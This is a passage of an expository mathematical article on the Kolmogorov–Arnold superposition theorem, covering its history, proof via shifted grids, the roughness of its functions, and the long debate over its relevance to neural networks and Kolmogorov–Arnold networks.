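# The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem as a basis for approximating and explaining neural network activations

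## What the theorem says and how it resembles a neural network

The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, also known as the superposition theorem, is a result in mathematical analysis about continuous functions of several variables, meaning functions whose output changes only slightly when the inputs change slightly. The Soviet mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in 1956 and 1957 that every such function on a cube can be written exactly using only functions of one variable and addition. The theorem has drawn new attention since 2024 because of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which are neural networks made of learned one-variable curves. Their designers hope that people will understand them more easily than ordinary networks, but researchers disagree about how much the theorem supports that hope.

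The theorem grew out of the thirteenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, which concerned the equation $x^7 + ax^3 + bx^2 + cx + 1 = 0$. Algebraists could already reduce every equation of the seventh degree to this form. Its solution $x$ depends on $a$, $b$ and $c$, and Hilbert asked whether that dependence could be built from functions of only two variables by feeding the outputs of some into others. He expected that it could not. Morris (2020), in *Hilbert 13*, recounts how it proved possible for continuous functions. In 1956 Kolmogorov showed that continuous functions of any number of variables can be built from functions of three variables. The next year Arnold, his 19-year-old student, reduced three to two, which refuted Hilbert's conjecture. Soon afterwards Kolmogorov (1957), in *On the representation of continuous functions of many variables*, reduced two to one, with addition as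 the only way of combining variables. Edens and Reichstein, in *Hilbert's 13th problem in prime characteristic*, list as open a stricter version of the problem that allows only algebraic functions (roughly, solutions of polynomial equations), but nothing about neural networks depends on that version.

### The formula

Let $f$ be a continuous function of $n$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, with $n$ at least 2. Then

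$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\Phi_1(s_1)+\Phi_2(s_2)+\cdots+\Phi_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1})$$

where each $s_q$ is an inner sum,

$$s_q=\varphi_{q,1}(x_1)+\varphi_{q,2}(x_2)+\cdots+\varphi_{q,n}(x_n)$$

and every $\varphi_{q,p}$ and every $\Phi_q$ is a continuous function of one variable. The $\varphi$'s are the inner functions and the $\Phi$'s are the outer functions. With two inputs $x$ and $y$, the recipe runs as follows. Apply one inner function to $x$ and another to $y$, add the two results, and apply an outer function to the sum. Do this five times, with different functions each time, and add up the five numbers.

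So two inputs call for 5 outer functions and 10 inner ones. Ten inputs call for 21 and 210. These counts depend only on the number of inputs: a flat plane and a wildly rippling surface over the same square both get five outer functions, and whatever complexity the surface has must go into the shapes of the curves. (Those shapes can be very rough, which matters a great deal later.)

The same inner functions also work for every continuous function $f$ on the cube, and only the outer functions depend on $f$. This is much stronger than saying that every function has some decomposition of this kind.

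Later mathematicians found versions that need fewer different functions. In the version Morris proves, a single outer function $g$ appears in all $2n+1$ terms, and each term needs only one inner function, which is multiplied by a different constant for each input. David Sprecher used a single inner function for all the terms, shifted along its axis from term to term. But Morris cites a proof that $2n+1$ is the smallest number of terms that works for all continuous functions.

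Multiplication makes a friendly example, since at first sight it seems to mix its two inputs in a way that addition cannot:

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}$$

The product $xy$ needs only two of the five terms the theorem allows. The inner functions are $x$ and $y$ for the first sum and $x$ and $-y$ for the second, and the corresponding outer functions are $u^2/4$ and $-u^2/4$. At $x=0.3$ and $y=0.5$, the sums are $0.8$ and $-0.2$, and their squares are $0.64$ and $0.04$. A quarter of the difference between the squares is $0.15$, which equals $0.3\times 0.5$.

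There are other ways to do it. Morris gives one that uses logarithms:

$$xy=e^{\log(x+1)+\log(y+1)}-\left(x+\tfrac12\right)-\left(y+\tfrac12\right)$$

At the same point this comes to $1.95-0.8-1.0$, again $0.15$. The curves are quite different and the function is the same.

These examples do not show the universality of the inner functions. The sums $x+y$ and $x-y$ suit multiplication, but they cannot represent many other functions. Suppose a function has the form $g(x+y)+h(x-y)$, and we add its values at $(\tfrac12,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$, then subtract its values at $(0,\tfrac12)$ and $(1,\tfrac12)$. The sum $x+y$ takes the values $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ on both pairs of points, so $g$ cancels. The difference $x-y$ takes the values $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ on both pairs, so $h$ cancels too, and the total is zero for any $g$ and $h$. The same calculation gives zero for $xy$ but $-\tfrac14$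 for $x^2y$, so no choice of outer functions on these two sums can produce $x^2y$. For two inputs, Kolmogorov found five sums for which no such obstruction exists.

### The network in the formula

The ordinary kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a function of one variable called the activation function. A common activation function turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The number a unit produces on a given input is its activation. For example, if a unit with this function has weights $1$ and $-1$ and no constant, the inputs $0.3$ and $0.5$ give a total of $-0.2$ and an activation of $0$. With the inputs swapped, the activation is $0.2$. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.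 Training adjusts the weights and constants, usually in many small steps, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The designer of a standard MLP chooses the activation function, and training does not change it.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in 1987 that Kolmogorov's formula also describes a network. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) sets out the correspondence layer by layer (KART is the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem and UAT the universal approximation theorem). The first hidden layer has $n(2n+1)$ units, each of which applies one inner function to a single input. The second has $2n+1$ units, each of which adds up $n$ outputs of the first layer and applies an outer function to the sum. The output unit then adds up the results. For two inputs, the layers have ten units, five units and one unit. Hecht-Nielsen described the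 network as having three layers because he counted the input and output and merged the inner functions into the middle layer, whereas *On the Kolmogorov neural networks* (Ismayilova and Ismailov, 2023) describes the same formula as a model with two hidden layers.

Kolmogorov's network resembles an MLP but adapts to a target differently. An MLP learns only by adjusting its weights, and its activation functions are fixed and simple. Kolmogorov's network has no adjustable weights on its connections, so each new target requires new outer activation functions. Hecht-Nielsen did not offer a way to find these functions and called his result strictly an existence theorem.

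The usual theoretical justification for MLPs is a different result, the universal approximation theorem. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x-\theta_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, the same in every unit, and the weights $w_i$, constants $\theta_i$ and coefficients $c_i$ are free. Choose a continuous target on a closed and bounded set, and choose a tolerance, however small. Some network of this form then stays within the tolerance everywhere on the set. Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken proved in 1993 that this works for every continuous $\sigma$ except polynomials. So the universal approximation theorem gives an approximate fit with a fixed activation function and as many units as the job takes. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem gives an exact fit with a fixed number of units, at the price of activation functions that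 vary with the target.

Ismailov shows that whether an MLP needs more units for better accuracy depends on its number of inputs and hidden layers. With one hidden layer and two or more inputs, no fixed number of units can approximate every continuous target to every tolerance, whatever continuous activation function is used. With a single input, one hidden unit is enough. Ismailov lists all the polynomials with rational coefficients and builds an activation function whose graph contains them one after another, each on its own stretch of the number line. Some polynomial on the list comes as close as one likes to any given continuous curve on an interval, so the unit can approximate the curve by shifting its input to the stretch containing that polynomial. With several inputs and two hidden layers, he combines this construction with Kolmogorov's formula, approximating each inner and outer function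 by a shifted copy of the same activation function, and the number of units again stays fixed at every tolerance.

Such a network is complicated even with one hidden unit, because its activation function contains infinitely many different curves. The number of units measures a network's complexity only if the functions inside the units are themselves simple. Likewise, having only five outer functions does not make Kolmogorov's formula simple if those functions are complicated.

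### Which functions the theorem covers

The original theorem covers continuous functions on the closed cube, which includes its faces. It extends easily to any compact (closed and bounded) subset of $n$-dimensional space. Any such set fits inside a large enough closed cube, and the Tietze extension theorem, a standard result, lets us extend the function continuously to the whole cube and apply the formula there.

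Ismailov collects published statements that go further than this. Several articles state the theorem for continuous functions on any bounded domain, even one that does not include its boundary. Continuous functions on such a domain can be unbounded. On the open interval from 0 to 1, for example, $1/x$ is continuous but grows without limit near 0, so no continuous function on the closed interval agrees with it. With two inputs, $1/(xy)$ is likewise continuous but unbounded on the open square. Kolmogorov's inner functions are continuous on closed intervals, so their sums stay within a closed, bounded interval, and continuous outer functions on that interval are bounded as well. A finite sum of these outer functions is therefore bounded too and cannot equal $1/(xy)$ on the whole open square.

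Other articles omit the word "continuous". Ismailov's main example comes from the 2024 paper that introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, where addition is described as in a sense the only true function of several variables, since all others can be written using sums and one-variable functions. The original theorem does not cover division, which is a function of two variables that is not continuous everywhere. Ismailov grants that the broader claims are true, but they follow from a later theorem, not the original one.

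*A three layer neural network can represent any multivariate function* (Ismailov, 2020) proves that later theorem. It keeps the universal inner functions and the $2n+1$ terms but allows any target, continuous or not. The proof uses the kind of cancellation that ruled out $x^2y$ above. Suppose that for some finite set of points, with suitable positive and negative weights, all $2n+1$ inner sums cancelled in that way. Every continuous function would then have a weighted total of zero over those points, because every continuous function has Kolmogorov's form. But some continuous function equals $1$ at the points with positive weights and $-1$ at the points with negative weights, so its weighted total is positive. No such set of points can therefore exist, and Ismailov shows that this is enough to define outer functions for every target, including one that assigns an unrelated number to each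 point of the square.

The last step uses Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without showing how to construct them. Ismailov therefore doubts that his theorem can be used directly in practical problems. *On the Kolmogorov neural networks* strengthens the result by showing that a single outer function is enough and that this function is continuous whenever the target function is.

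In the most recent extension, *Kolmogorov-Arnold stability for discontinuous functions*, Dzhenzher (2026) studies distortions of the values in the hidden layer. He shows that for any countable list of continuous, reversible distortions, one can choose the inner functions in advance so that a suitable outer function still exists after each distortion. Dzhenzher presents this as a guarantee that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are robust under attack. That seems too strong, because the outer function has to be chosen again once the distortion is known, and the theorem gives no protection to a network that keeps its old one.

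### Two ambiguous words

"Superposition" in the theorem's name means composition, where one function takes the output of another as its input. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the same word for something unrelated. They say a network is in superposition when it stores more features (properties of the input that it registers, such as whether a text is in French) than it has neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several of them. The theorem has no bearing on whether networks do this.

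"Interpretable" causes more trouble, because people on both sides of the argument about Kolmogorov–Arnold networks use it for different things. Someone who calls a network interpretable may mean any of the following:

- One can inspect the parts, for example by plotting each one-variable function and looking at it.
- The whole network has a short description, such as a formula that fits on one line.
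- The description is faithful, which means that it describes the computation the network performs and not merely one with similar outputs.
- The description is stable, so that training the same network again from a different random start leads to the same account.
- A person can use the description to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

A network can have some of these properties without the others. Someone could plot all 210 inner functions of a ten-input network on a few pages and still not know what the network does with a given input. The two formulas for $xy$ show how faithfulness and stability can fail even when the description is short and every output is right. Suppose a network has learned to multiply numbers between 0 and 1 using squares, and an analyst explains it with the logarithm formula. No test on that range would reveal the mistake, but it would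 show up quickly outside the range. At $x=-2$ and $y=0.5$, the squares formula gives the correct answer, $-1$, but the logarithm formula requires the logarithm of $-1$, which is not a real number. A second training run might produce a network that does use logarithms, and the same explanation would then be right for that network but wrong for the first.

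## How the proof works and why its functions are rough

Two inputs are enough to show how the proof works and where its rough functions come from. Each of Kolmogorov's inner sums turns the pair of inputs into a single number, which is the only input to an outer function. This loses information, because no continuous function from a square to a line gives every point a different value. The proof therefore separates small blocks of the square instead of single points. It uses several overlapping sets of blocks and then repeatedly corrects the remaining error.

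### Blocks and addresses

A single grid divides each side of the unit square into ten equal intervals, numbered 0 to 9, which gives 100 blocks. In block (7, 2), $x$ lies in interval 7, between 0.7 and 0.8, and $y$ lies in interval 2, between 0.2 and 0.3. The inner function $\varphi$ equals the interval's number on nearly the whole interval, then climbs to the next number in a narrow gap at the end so that it stays continuous. Then $\varphi(x)+\sqrt2\,\varphi(y)$ is constant on each block apart from the gaps. This constant is the block's address, which for block (7, 2) is $7+2\sqrt2$, or about 9.83.

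No two blocks have the same address, because $\sqrt2$ is irrational. If blocks $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$ had the same address and $b \neq b'$, then $\sqrt2$ would equal the fraction $(a-a')/(b'-b)$. If $b = b'$, then $a$ would equal $a'$ too, so the blocks would be the same. With a multiplier of 1 instead of $\sqrt2$, blocks (7, 2) and (4, 5) would both have the address 9.

An outer function can now store one number for each address. To imitate the target $xy$, let it store the value of $xy$ at the centre of each block. For any input in block (7, 2), the inner functions produce 9.83 and the outer function returns $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$. Here are four consecutive addresses:

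| Block | Centre | Address | Stored value of $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | (0.75, 0.25) | 9.83 | 0.1875 |
| (0, 7) | (0.05, 0.75) | 9.90 | 0.0375 |
| (3, 5) | (0.35, 0.55) | 10.07 | 0.1925 |
| (6, 3) | (0.65, 0.35) | 10.24 | 0.2275 |

These addresses are consecutive, but their blocks are far apart in the square. The outer function therefore has to fall from 0.1875 to 0.0375 and climb back to 0.1925 within a quarter of a unit. It is jagged even though the target $xy$ is smooth, because of the order in which the addresses arrange the blocks.

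Finer grids make the function steeper. The addresses above run from 0 to about 21.7. If we rescale that range to length 1, the first drop in the table has a slope of about $-46$. With a hundred intervals a side, blocks (0, 99) and (99, 29) have neighbouring addresses, 140.007 and 140.012, and stored values of 0.005 and 0.294. The slope between them is about 13,700 when the address range is again rescaled to length 1.

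The outer function is rough even without the irrational multiplier. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Against Bounded Translations* (Dzhenzher, 2026) uses addresses that work like the digits of a number. On the ten-interval grid, this amounts to replacing $\sqrt2$ by 10, so block (7, 2) gets the address 27. The addresses then run through the square row by row. Along the row where $y$ is about 0.25, the stored values climb steadily from 0.0125 to 0.2375, then drop to 0.0175 at the start of the next row. The outer function is now a regular sawtooth, but it has ten teeth, and a hundred-interval grid would give it a hundred.

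All this is an illustration of one step and not the full construction. A single grid gives a rough copy of $xy$ outside the gaps, whereas the theorem promises exact equality everywhere. (The evenly spaced values of $\varphi$ also turn out to be a bad choice in the long run, for a reason that comes up below.)

### Five grids and repeated correction

The first problem is that when $x$ or $y$ lies in a gap, the sum falls between the proper values and may match the address of an unrelated block, so the outer function can return a badly wrong number. The gaps are unavoidable because $\varphi$ is continuous. Kolmogorov therefore used several copies of the grid, shifted so that their gaps do not line up. With two inputs, each copy looks like city blocks separated by roads, and Actor and Knepley (2017), in *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem*,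 mention that Arnold called the copies "towns".

Morris draws the five grids for a side cut into tenths. The first grid has gaps from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.5 to 0.6, the second from 0.1 to 0.2 and from 0.6 to 0.7, and so on. The intervals between the gaps, most of them 0.4 long, form the sides of the blocks. Each $x$ falls in a gap of at most one grid, and so does each $y$. Every point of the square therefore lies inside a block in at least three of the five grids. For example, the point $(0.25, 0.62)$ has its $x$ in a gap of the third grid and its $y$ in a gap of the second, but it lies inside a block in the first, fourth and fifth grids.

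Each grid has its own inner function, which is constant on each interval. The constants are distinct rational numbers, so no two blocks share an address, even in different grids.

Dzhenzher and Freedman (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Stability*, next set the outer function at each address to a third of the target's value on the corresponding block. Suppose the target stays between $-1$ and $1$ and the grids are so fine that it hardly changes within a block. At any point, at least three of the five sums hit a correct address, and the outer function's values at those three add up to roughly the target's value. The other two sums may land anywhere, but the outer function never exceeds $\tfrac13$ in size, so together they add at most $\tfrac23$ to the error. The target's variation within a block can add a small amount more.

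That is a poor approximation, but it is better than returning zero everywhere, which could be wrong by 1. Four grids would give no such improvement, because only two sums would be sure to hit a correct address. The outer function would then have to store half the target value at each address, so the other two sums could add an error of $2\times\tfrac12=1$.

The remaining error then becomes the new target, and the procedure is repeated. The outer function in Morris's proof is even cruder, since it takes only the value $\tfrac17$ or $-\tfrac17$ on each block, according to the target's sign there. Where the sign changes, the target is small and any value between these will do. Each round still cuts the largest error to less than $\tfrac89$ of what it was, so 40 rounds bring it below one percent of its original size. The outer functions of successive rounds shrink at the same rate, so they add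 up to a single continuous function, and in the limit the error is zero.

Using more grids instead of more rounds also reduces the error. Dzhenzher shows that for two inputs, a single round with $m$ grids leaves an error of at most $2/(m-2)$ times the target's size, plus the variation within a block. About 200 grids therefore give an accuracy of one percent if the blocks are small enough. But a single round never becomes exact, and the theorem uses only five terms.

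A second difficulty is that the inner functions must stay the same in every round, but later rounds need finer grids because the leftover error usually varies faster than the original target. Kolmogorov built all the grids into the inner functions from the start. As Actor and Knepley describe his proof, these functions are nearly constant on the intervals of the first grid, even closer to constant on the smaller intervals of the next, and so on without end. Each round then uses whichever grid is fine enough. In this version, a round leaves at most $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$ of the error, or five sixths for two inputs.

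Morris follows a later proof by Jean-Pierre Kahane and Torbjörn Hedberg, which avoids the nested grids. A choice of five continuous inner functions is called good for a target of size 1 if some outer function of size at most $\tfrac17$ brings the error below $\tfrac78$. A good choice stays good under any small enough change, and any choice can be made good by an arbitrarily small change that turns its curves into very fine staircases. The Baire category theorem, a standard result in topology, guarantees that some choice meets all of countably many requirements if each has these two properties. Some countable list of targets comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function of size 1, so a single choice of inner functions is good for the whole list. Any other target is within $\tfrac1{72}$ of one on the list, so its error comes down to at most $\tfrac78+\tfrac1{72}=\tfrac89$. The remaining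 error, scaled back up to size 1, is another target, so the same inner functions can be used to reduce it again.

This proof is short but does not construct any inner functions. It does show that all choices of them work, except for a set that is negligible in the theorem's topological sense.

### One set of inner functions for every target

In both versions, the inner functions do not depend on the target, so all the information about the target is in the outer functions. On the ten-interval grid, changing the target from $xy$ to $x-y$ would change the four stored values in the table to $0.5$, $-0.7$, $-0.2$ and $0.3$, but would not change $\varphi$ or the addresses. The plots of the inner functions could be identical for a Kolmogorov network that computes multiplication and one that computes the temperature across a region, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain a network by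 looking at its curves.

The five inner sums assign five numbers to each point of the square. Braun and Griebel, in *On a constructive proof of Kolmogorov's superposition theorem*, point out that these numbers, as coordinates, place the square in five-dimensional space without tearing it or making it touch itself. It takes all five numbers to tell every pair of points apart, but each outer function receives only one.

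The proof also explains why George Lorentz could replace all the outer functions with a single one. The addresses in the five grids are all different, so one function has room for the values of all five. For two inputs, Sprecher's version with one shifted inner function $\psi$ reads

$$f(x,y)=\sum_{q=0}^{4}\Phi_q\bigl(\psi(x+qa)+\alpha\,\psi(y+qa)\bigr)$$

If we build $\psi$ from decimal digits, the shift $a$ is $1/90$ and the multiplier $\alpha$ is $0.1010001\ldots$, with ones in decimal places 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. These constants depend on the number of inputs but not on the target function. Ismailov notes that one can combine the two versions into one with a single outer and a single inner function. Neither change reduces the number of terms. Dzhenzher credits Yaki Sternfeld with proving that $2n+1$ is the minimum.

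### What the computed functions look like

The inner functions have to be so uneven because they can climb very little inside the intervals. Suppose two increasing inner functions each climb from 0 to 1, so their sum covers a segment of length 2, and suppose there are a hundred intervals a side. The sum must map the 10,000 blocks to separate stretches of that segment. The length of a block's stretch is the first function's climb across the block's $x$-interval plus the second's climb across its $y$-interval. The sum of all these lengths counts each interval's climb a hundred times, and it cannot exceed 2. So the two functions together can climb at most 0.02 inside the intervals, and the other 99 percent of the climb has to take place in the gaps between intervals.

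In constructions like Sprecher's, smaller intervals then fill most of each gap at the next level, and the same limit applies to them, so the function's increase is confined to less and less of the line. Song, Toscano and Wang (2025) report in *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov-Arnold Superpositions with C^2-Smoothness* that in most existing constructions, if not all, the inner functions are staircases whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

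Sprecher published an algorithm in the 1990s that defined $\psi$ digit by digit, and his proof that it worked relied on $\psi$ being continuous and increasing. Braun and Griebel showed that it is neither. With two input variables and decimal digits, his $\psi$ equals 0.55175 at 0.58999 but only 0.55 at 0.59. Mario Köppen had noticed the problem in 2002 and proposed a corrected definition, but he did not prove that it had the required properties. Braun and Griebel proved that it does, and that Sprecher's algorithm converges when it uses Köppen's function. They say this is, as far as they know, the first correct constructive proof of the theorem.

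Köppen's function rises unevenly. It equals 0.5 at x = 0.5, 0.508 at x = 0.58, 0.5545 at x = 0.59 and 0.6 at x = 0.6, so only 8 percent of the increase occurs in the first four fifths of the interval. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale. Between x = 0.5 and x = 0.51 the function rises by 0.001, and less than a thousandth of that increase occurs before x = 0.508.

Song and colleagues measure this roughness by the function's Hölder exponent, which is $\ln 2/\ln\gamma$ for digits in base $\gamma$. Hölder continuity limits how far apart two values of the function can be, given the distance between their inputs. In base 10 the exponent is about 0.3, so bringing two inputs ten times closer together only halves the limit. For a function with bounded slope, the limit would shrink tenfold.

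The outer functions in Braun and Griebel's algorithm are even harder to work with. For two inputs and five terms, each round adds a function with one plateau per block. Each plateau's height is one fifth of the value to be stored, and the added function returns to zero between plateaus. With a hundred intervals a side, there are about 10,000 plateaus, each less than a millionth wide, with a ramp a ten-millionth wide on each side. The added function is zero on about 99 percent of its domain. Later rounds add finer sets of plateaus.

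A computer can run only finitely many rounds, so in practice the algorithm only approximates the target. The number of rounds needed for a given relative accuracy is the same for every target, but a target that oscillates a lot requires very fine grids. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, since a hundred intervals per side give 10,000 blocks for two inputs and $10^{20}$ for ten. Braun and Griebel themselves call the algorithm "highly inefficient in higher dimensions". *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos, 2025) cites the theorem's "highly irregular and erratic" functions as a reason why a representation in one-variable functions may be hard to interpret. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio had already used this roughness in 1989 to argue that the theorem is irrelevant to neural networks.

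### How much smoothness is possible

Less rough inner functions would remove much of this trouble, and the $\sqrt2$ example seems to suggest some. If we keep refining its grid and scale the steps to match, the staircase $\varphi$ approaches the straight line $\varphi(x)=x$, and the sum becomes $x+\sqrt2\,y$. This candidate appears to meet Kolmogorov's conditions, since each block has its own address at every stage, so Actor and Knepley work through it.

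In the limit, the separation breaks down. The points $(0,\,1/(2\sqrt2))$ and $(0.5,\,0)$ both give a sum of 0.5. Shifting a straight line only adds a constant, so the terms from the other four grids also depend only on $x+\sqrt2\,y$. The total of all five terms must therefore be equal at the two points, so these inner functions cannot represent even the target $f(x,y)=x$, which is 0 at the first point and 0.5 at the second.

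Anatoli Vitushkin, a student of Kolmogorov, proved in 1954 that the problem extends from straight lines to continuously differentiable functions, whose slope exists at every point and varies continuously. Some continuously differentiable targets have no representation of Kolmogorov's kind in which all the inner and outer functions are also continuously differentiable. *A proof of the existence of analytic functions of several variables* (Vitushkin, 1964) showed that the same is true of some analytic targets, which are smoother still because they equal a convergent power series near each point.

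The theorem that Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin proved in 1967 is the most informative version because it shows that the smooth inner functions cause the failure. In Actor and Knepley's statement of it, the inner sums are any fixed, finite set of continuously differentiable functions, and the outer functions can be any continuous functions. The targets that can be represented this way are nowhere dense among the continuous functions, and even some polynomial is missing. Some continuous targets therefore cannot be approximated by these sums beyond a certain accuracy. Kaufman (1974), in *Linear superposition of smooth functions*, gave a simple proof of a related impossibility, in which smooth inner mappings reduce the number of variables by just one and still cannot represent every continuous function.

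So the theorem rules out a fixed, finite set of smooth inner sums that serves all targets. It does not stop a particular target from having a smooth representation of its own. The sums $x+y$ and $x-y$ could not produce $x^2y$, but with $y$ as a third sum we get

$$x^2y=\frac{(x+y)^3-(x-y)^3-2y^3}{6}$$

and every curve in it is a cubic. Any polynomial in two variables has such a formula, with at most one more sum than its degree. The polynomial that Vitushkin and Henkin's theorem guarantees to be missing depends on which inner sums one fixed beforehand.

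Another way to avoid rough functions is to accept an approximation and let the number of terms grow. Song and colleagues construct strictly increasing inner functions with continuous second derivatives, and matching outer functions, so that the error goes to zero as the number of terms increases. They also point out that the slopes of the smooth functions in an earlier attempt by Boris Igelnik and Neel Parikh grow rapidly in the narrow gaps as the approximation improves, rather than staying bounded as Igelnik and Parikh claimed.

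If exactness and universality both have to stay, the best-known option is a Lipschitz condition. A function is Lipschitz with constant 1 if its values at two points are never further apart than the points themselves:

$$|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')|\le|x-x'|$$

A function with bounded steepness may have corners, even infinitely many, but it has no vertical or nearly vertical stretches. Buma Fridman proved in 1967 that all the inner functions in Kolmogorov's theorem can satisfy this condition. They cannot all meet the slightly stricter condition that their slopes vary continuously.

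Fridman's functions cannot have a slope above 1, so their gaps must keep a certain total length at every level. Actor and Knepley turned the idea into an algorithm. It starts with one long interval on which the function is constant, and each round cuts a small gap around the midpoint of every interval still too long. If a cut would leave some point without enough blocks, the algorithm first puts a short flat "plug" into an existing gap. After $j$ rounds no slope exceeds $1-2^{-j}$, so the limit is Lipschitz with constant 1. Actor and Knepley ran the algorithm for eleven rounds and suggested that the smoother inner functions should answer concerns about practical use, but they left the outer functions for a later paper.

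But the outer functions encode the target function, and Fridman's condition doesn't limit their steepness. Dzhenzher and Freedman observe that the outer function in their proof "bounces around" between stored values, and that its steepness can grow without bound if large jumps occur between closer and closer addresses. Dzhenzher's approximate version bounds the slope of the outer functions by spacing the addresses widely, but this makes the inner functions steeper. With 100 intervals per side and a minimum spacing of 1 between addresses, the addresses of a single grid span about 10,000 units, and the inner functions must climb that far as $x$ and $y$ go from 0 to 1.

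## Whether the theorem says anything about ordinary networks

The units in an ordinary multilayer perceptron compute smoother functions than those in Kolmogorov's formula, and their activation function does not change with the target function. Researchers have therefore disagreed since the late 1980s about whether the theorem is relevant to such networks. They first argued about the exact formula, and have since moved on to approximate versions of it and the geometry of its proof.

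### The 1987 proposal and the 1989 reply

Hecht-Nielsen presented the theorem to neural network researchers in *Kolmogorov's mapping neural network existence theorem* (1987). Funahashi credits Uesaka (1971) and Poggio (1983) with seeing the connection earlier. The timing of the 1987 paper helped, because the proofs that networks of sigmoid units can approximate every continuous function came later, in 1988 and 1989. (A sigmoid is an activation function that goes from 0 to 1, usually in an S-shaped curve.) Kolmogorov's formula already guaranteed that some network of fixed size could compute any continuous function. Funahashi objected that the functions inside that network's units are not a sigmoid chosen in advance.

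Girosi and Poggio called the theorem irrelevant in *Representation Properties of Networks* (1989). They gave their reasons at length in their report *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989), objecting that the inner functions are not smooth and that the outer functions change with the target and have no fixed form with adjustable parameters.

Smoothness matters because a network that learns from examples can estimate the target at other inputs only if nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Neighbouring addresses in the proof often belong to distant blocks, so an example from one block doesn't help predict the value stored at the next address. For the same reason, a little noise can change the output a lot. On the hundred-interval grid described earlier, an error of 0.005 in a sum of about 140 can change an output from 0.005 to 0.294. Poggio and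 Girosi add that rough functions take more binary digits to store at a given accuracy, so a computer with finite precision would implement the formula very poorly.

They also use a result that Charles Stone published in 1982 to quantify how much smoothness helps. If the target function has $n$ variables and $p$ derivatives, the best achievable error with $N$ examples shrinks like $N^{-p/(2p+n)}$. Reaching an error of 0.05 then takes 8,000 examples for a twice-differentiable function of two variables, and more than a billion for one of ten variables. If the function of ten variables has ten derivatives, 8,000 examples are enough.

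By the same formula, a twice-differentiable function of one variable needs only about 1,800 examples. Reducing ten variables to one would therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed if it preserved smoothness, but Vitushkin had shown that in general it does not. He measured the simplicity of a class of functions roughly by the number of derivatives divided by the number of variables, and proved that one cannot build all functions with a given ratio out of functions with a higher ratio. Some functions with ten variables and ten derivatives, a ratio of 1, therefore cannot be built from one-variable functions with two derivatives, a ratio of 2. Poggio and Girosi wrote that little seemed to be known about the smoothness of Kolmogorov's outer functions in particular.

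The objection about parameters is that training adjusts numbers in units of a fixed form, but the outer functions in Kolmogorov's network are unspecified curves, and the theorem does not supply a family of curves to search. Poggio and Girosi point out that the right curve would take at least as many bits to describe as the target function, so finding it would not give a more compact description. They concluded that a usable exact representation "seems hopeless", but left open the possibility of good approximations.

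### Approximating the formula with sigmoid units

Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, took up that possibility. She observes that mathematicians mostly construct very rough functions as limits of smooth ones. A network only has to approximate its target, so it can use one of the smooth functions instead of the limit. Kolmogorov's construction requires each function to take certain values on finitely many intervals, and between them the function can take almost any values as long as it stays bounded.

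A sum of sigmoids can approximate any continuous function of one variable on a closed interval. One steep sigmoid makes one step, so ten with different positions and heights make a staircase with ten steps. Kůrková replaces every inner and outer function in the theorem with such a staircase, which gives an MLP with two hidden layers. For any continuous target and any tolerance, some network of this form stays within that tolerance of the target everywhere on the cube.

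The network can be very large. Kůrková's companion paper, *Kolmogorov's Theorem and Multilayer Neural Networks*, estimates the number of units as $nm(m+1)$ in the first hidden layer and $m^2(m+1)^n$ in the second. Here $m$ is at least $2n+1$, and it grows with the accuracy required and with how fast the target changes. These counts roughly match the construction, which has $nm$ inner staircases with $m+1$ steps each. For each of the $m$ terms, the outer function needs a step for each of the $(m+1)^n$ boxes in each of $m$ grids. With two inputs and $m=100$, this gives 20,200 units in the first layer and about 102 million in the second. With ten inputs, even the smallest permitted $m$, which is 21, gives about $10^{16}$ units.

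This answers the objection about parameters, because each outer function is now a sum of identical sigmoids whose positions and heights training could adjust, but it only partly answers the objection about smoothness. Each network is smooth if its sigmoid is, but greater accuracy requires more steps and steeper ones, and the staircases approach the same rough functions as before. Kůrková acknowledges that others had already proved that one hidden layer is enough for approximation. She defends her proof as more direct, because one can follow the construction and count the units.

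### Passing the target's smoothness to the outer function

Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, found a much cheaper construction by changing the representation itself. He considers targets that are $\beta$-smooth, meaning that

$$|f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{y})|\le Q\,|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}|^{\beta}$$

for some constant $Q$ and some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, where the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate. Lipschitz functions are the case $\beta=1$. Standard methods need about $m^n$ parameters to bring the error down to the order of $m^{-\beta}$. By his count, Kůrková's network needs more than $m^{n+4}$.

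For two inputs, his representation is

$$f(x,y)=g\left(\varphi(x)+\tfrac13\,\varphi(y)\right)$$

with one outer function and one inner function. The inner function $\varphi$ writes its input in binary, doubles each digit, puts a zero after it and reads the result in base 3. For example, 0.75 is 0.11 in binary, which becomes 0.202 in base 3, or about 0.741. Likewise, 0.25 is 0.01 in binary and becomes 0.002 in base 3, or about 0.074. Dividing the second number by 3 shifts its digits one place to the right, so the sum is 0.2022 in base 3, or about 0.765. The digits of $x$ and $y$ now alternate in a single number, and the outer function can recover both inputs from it.

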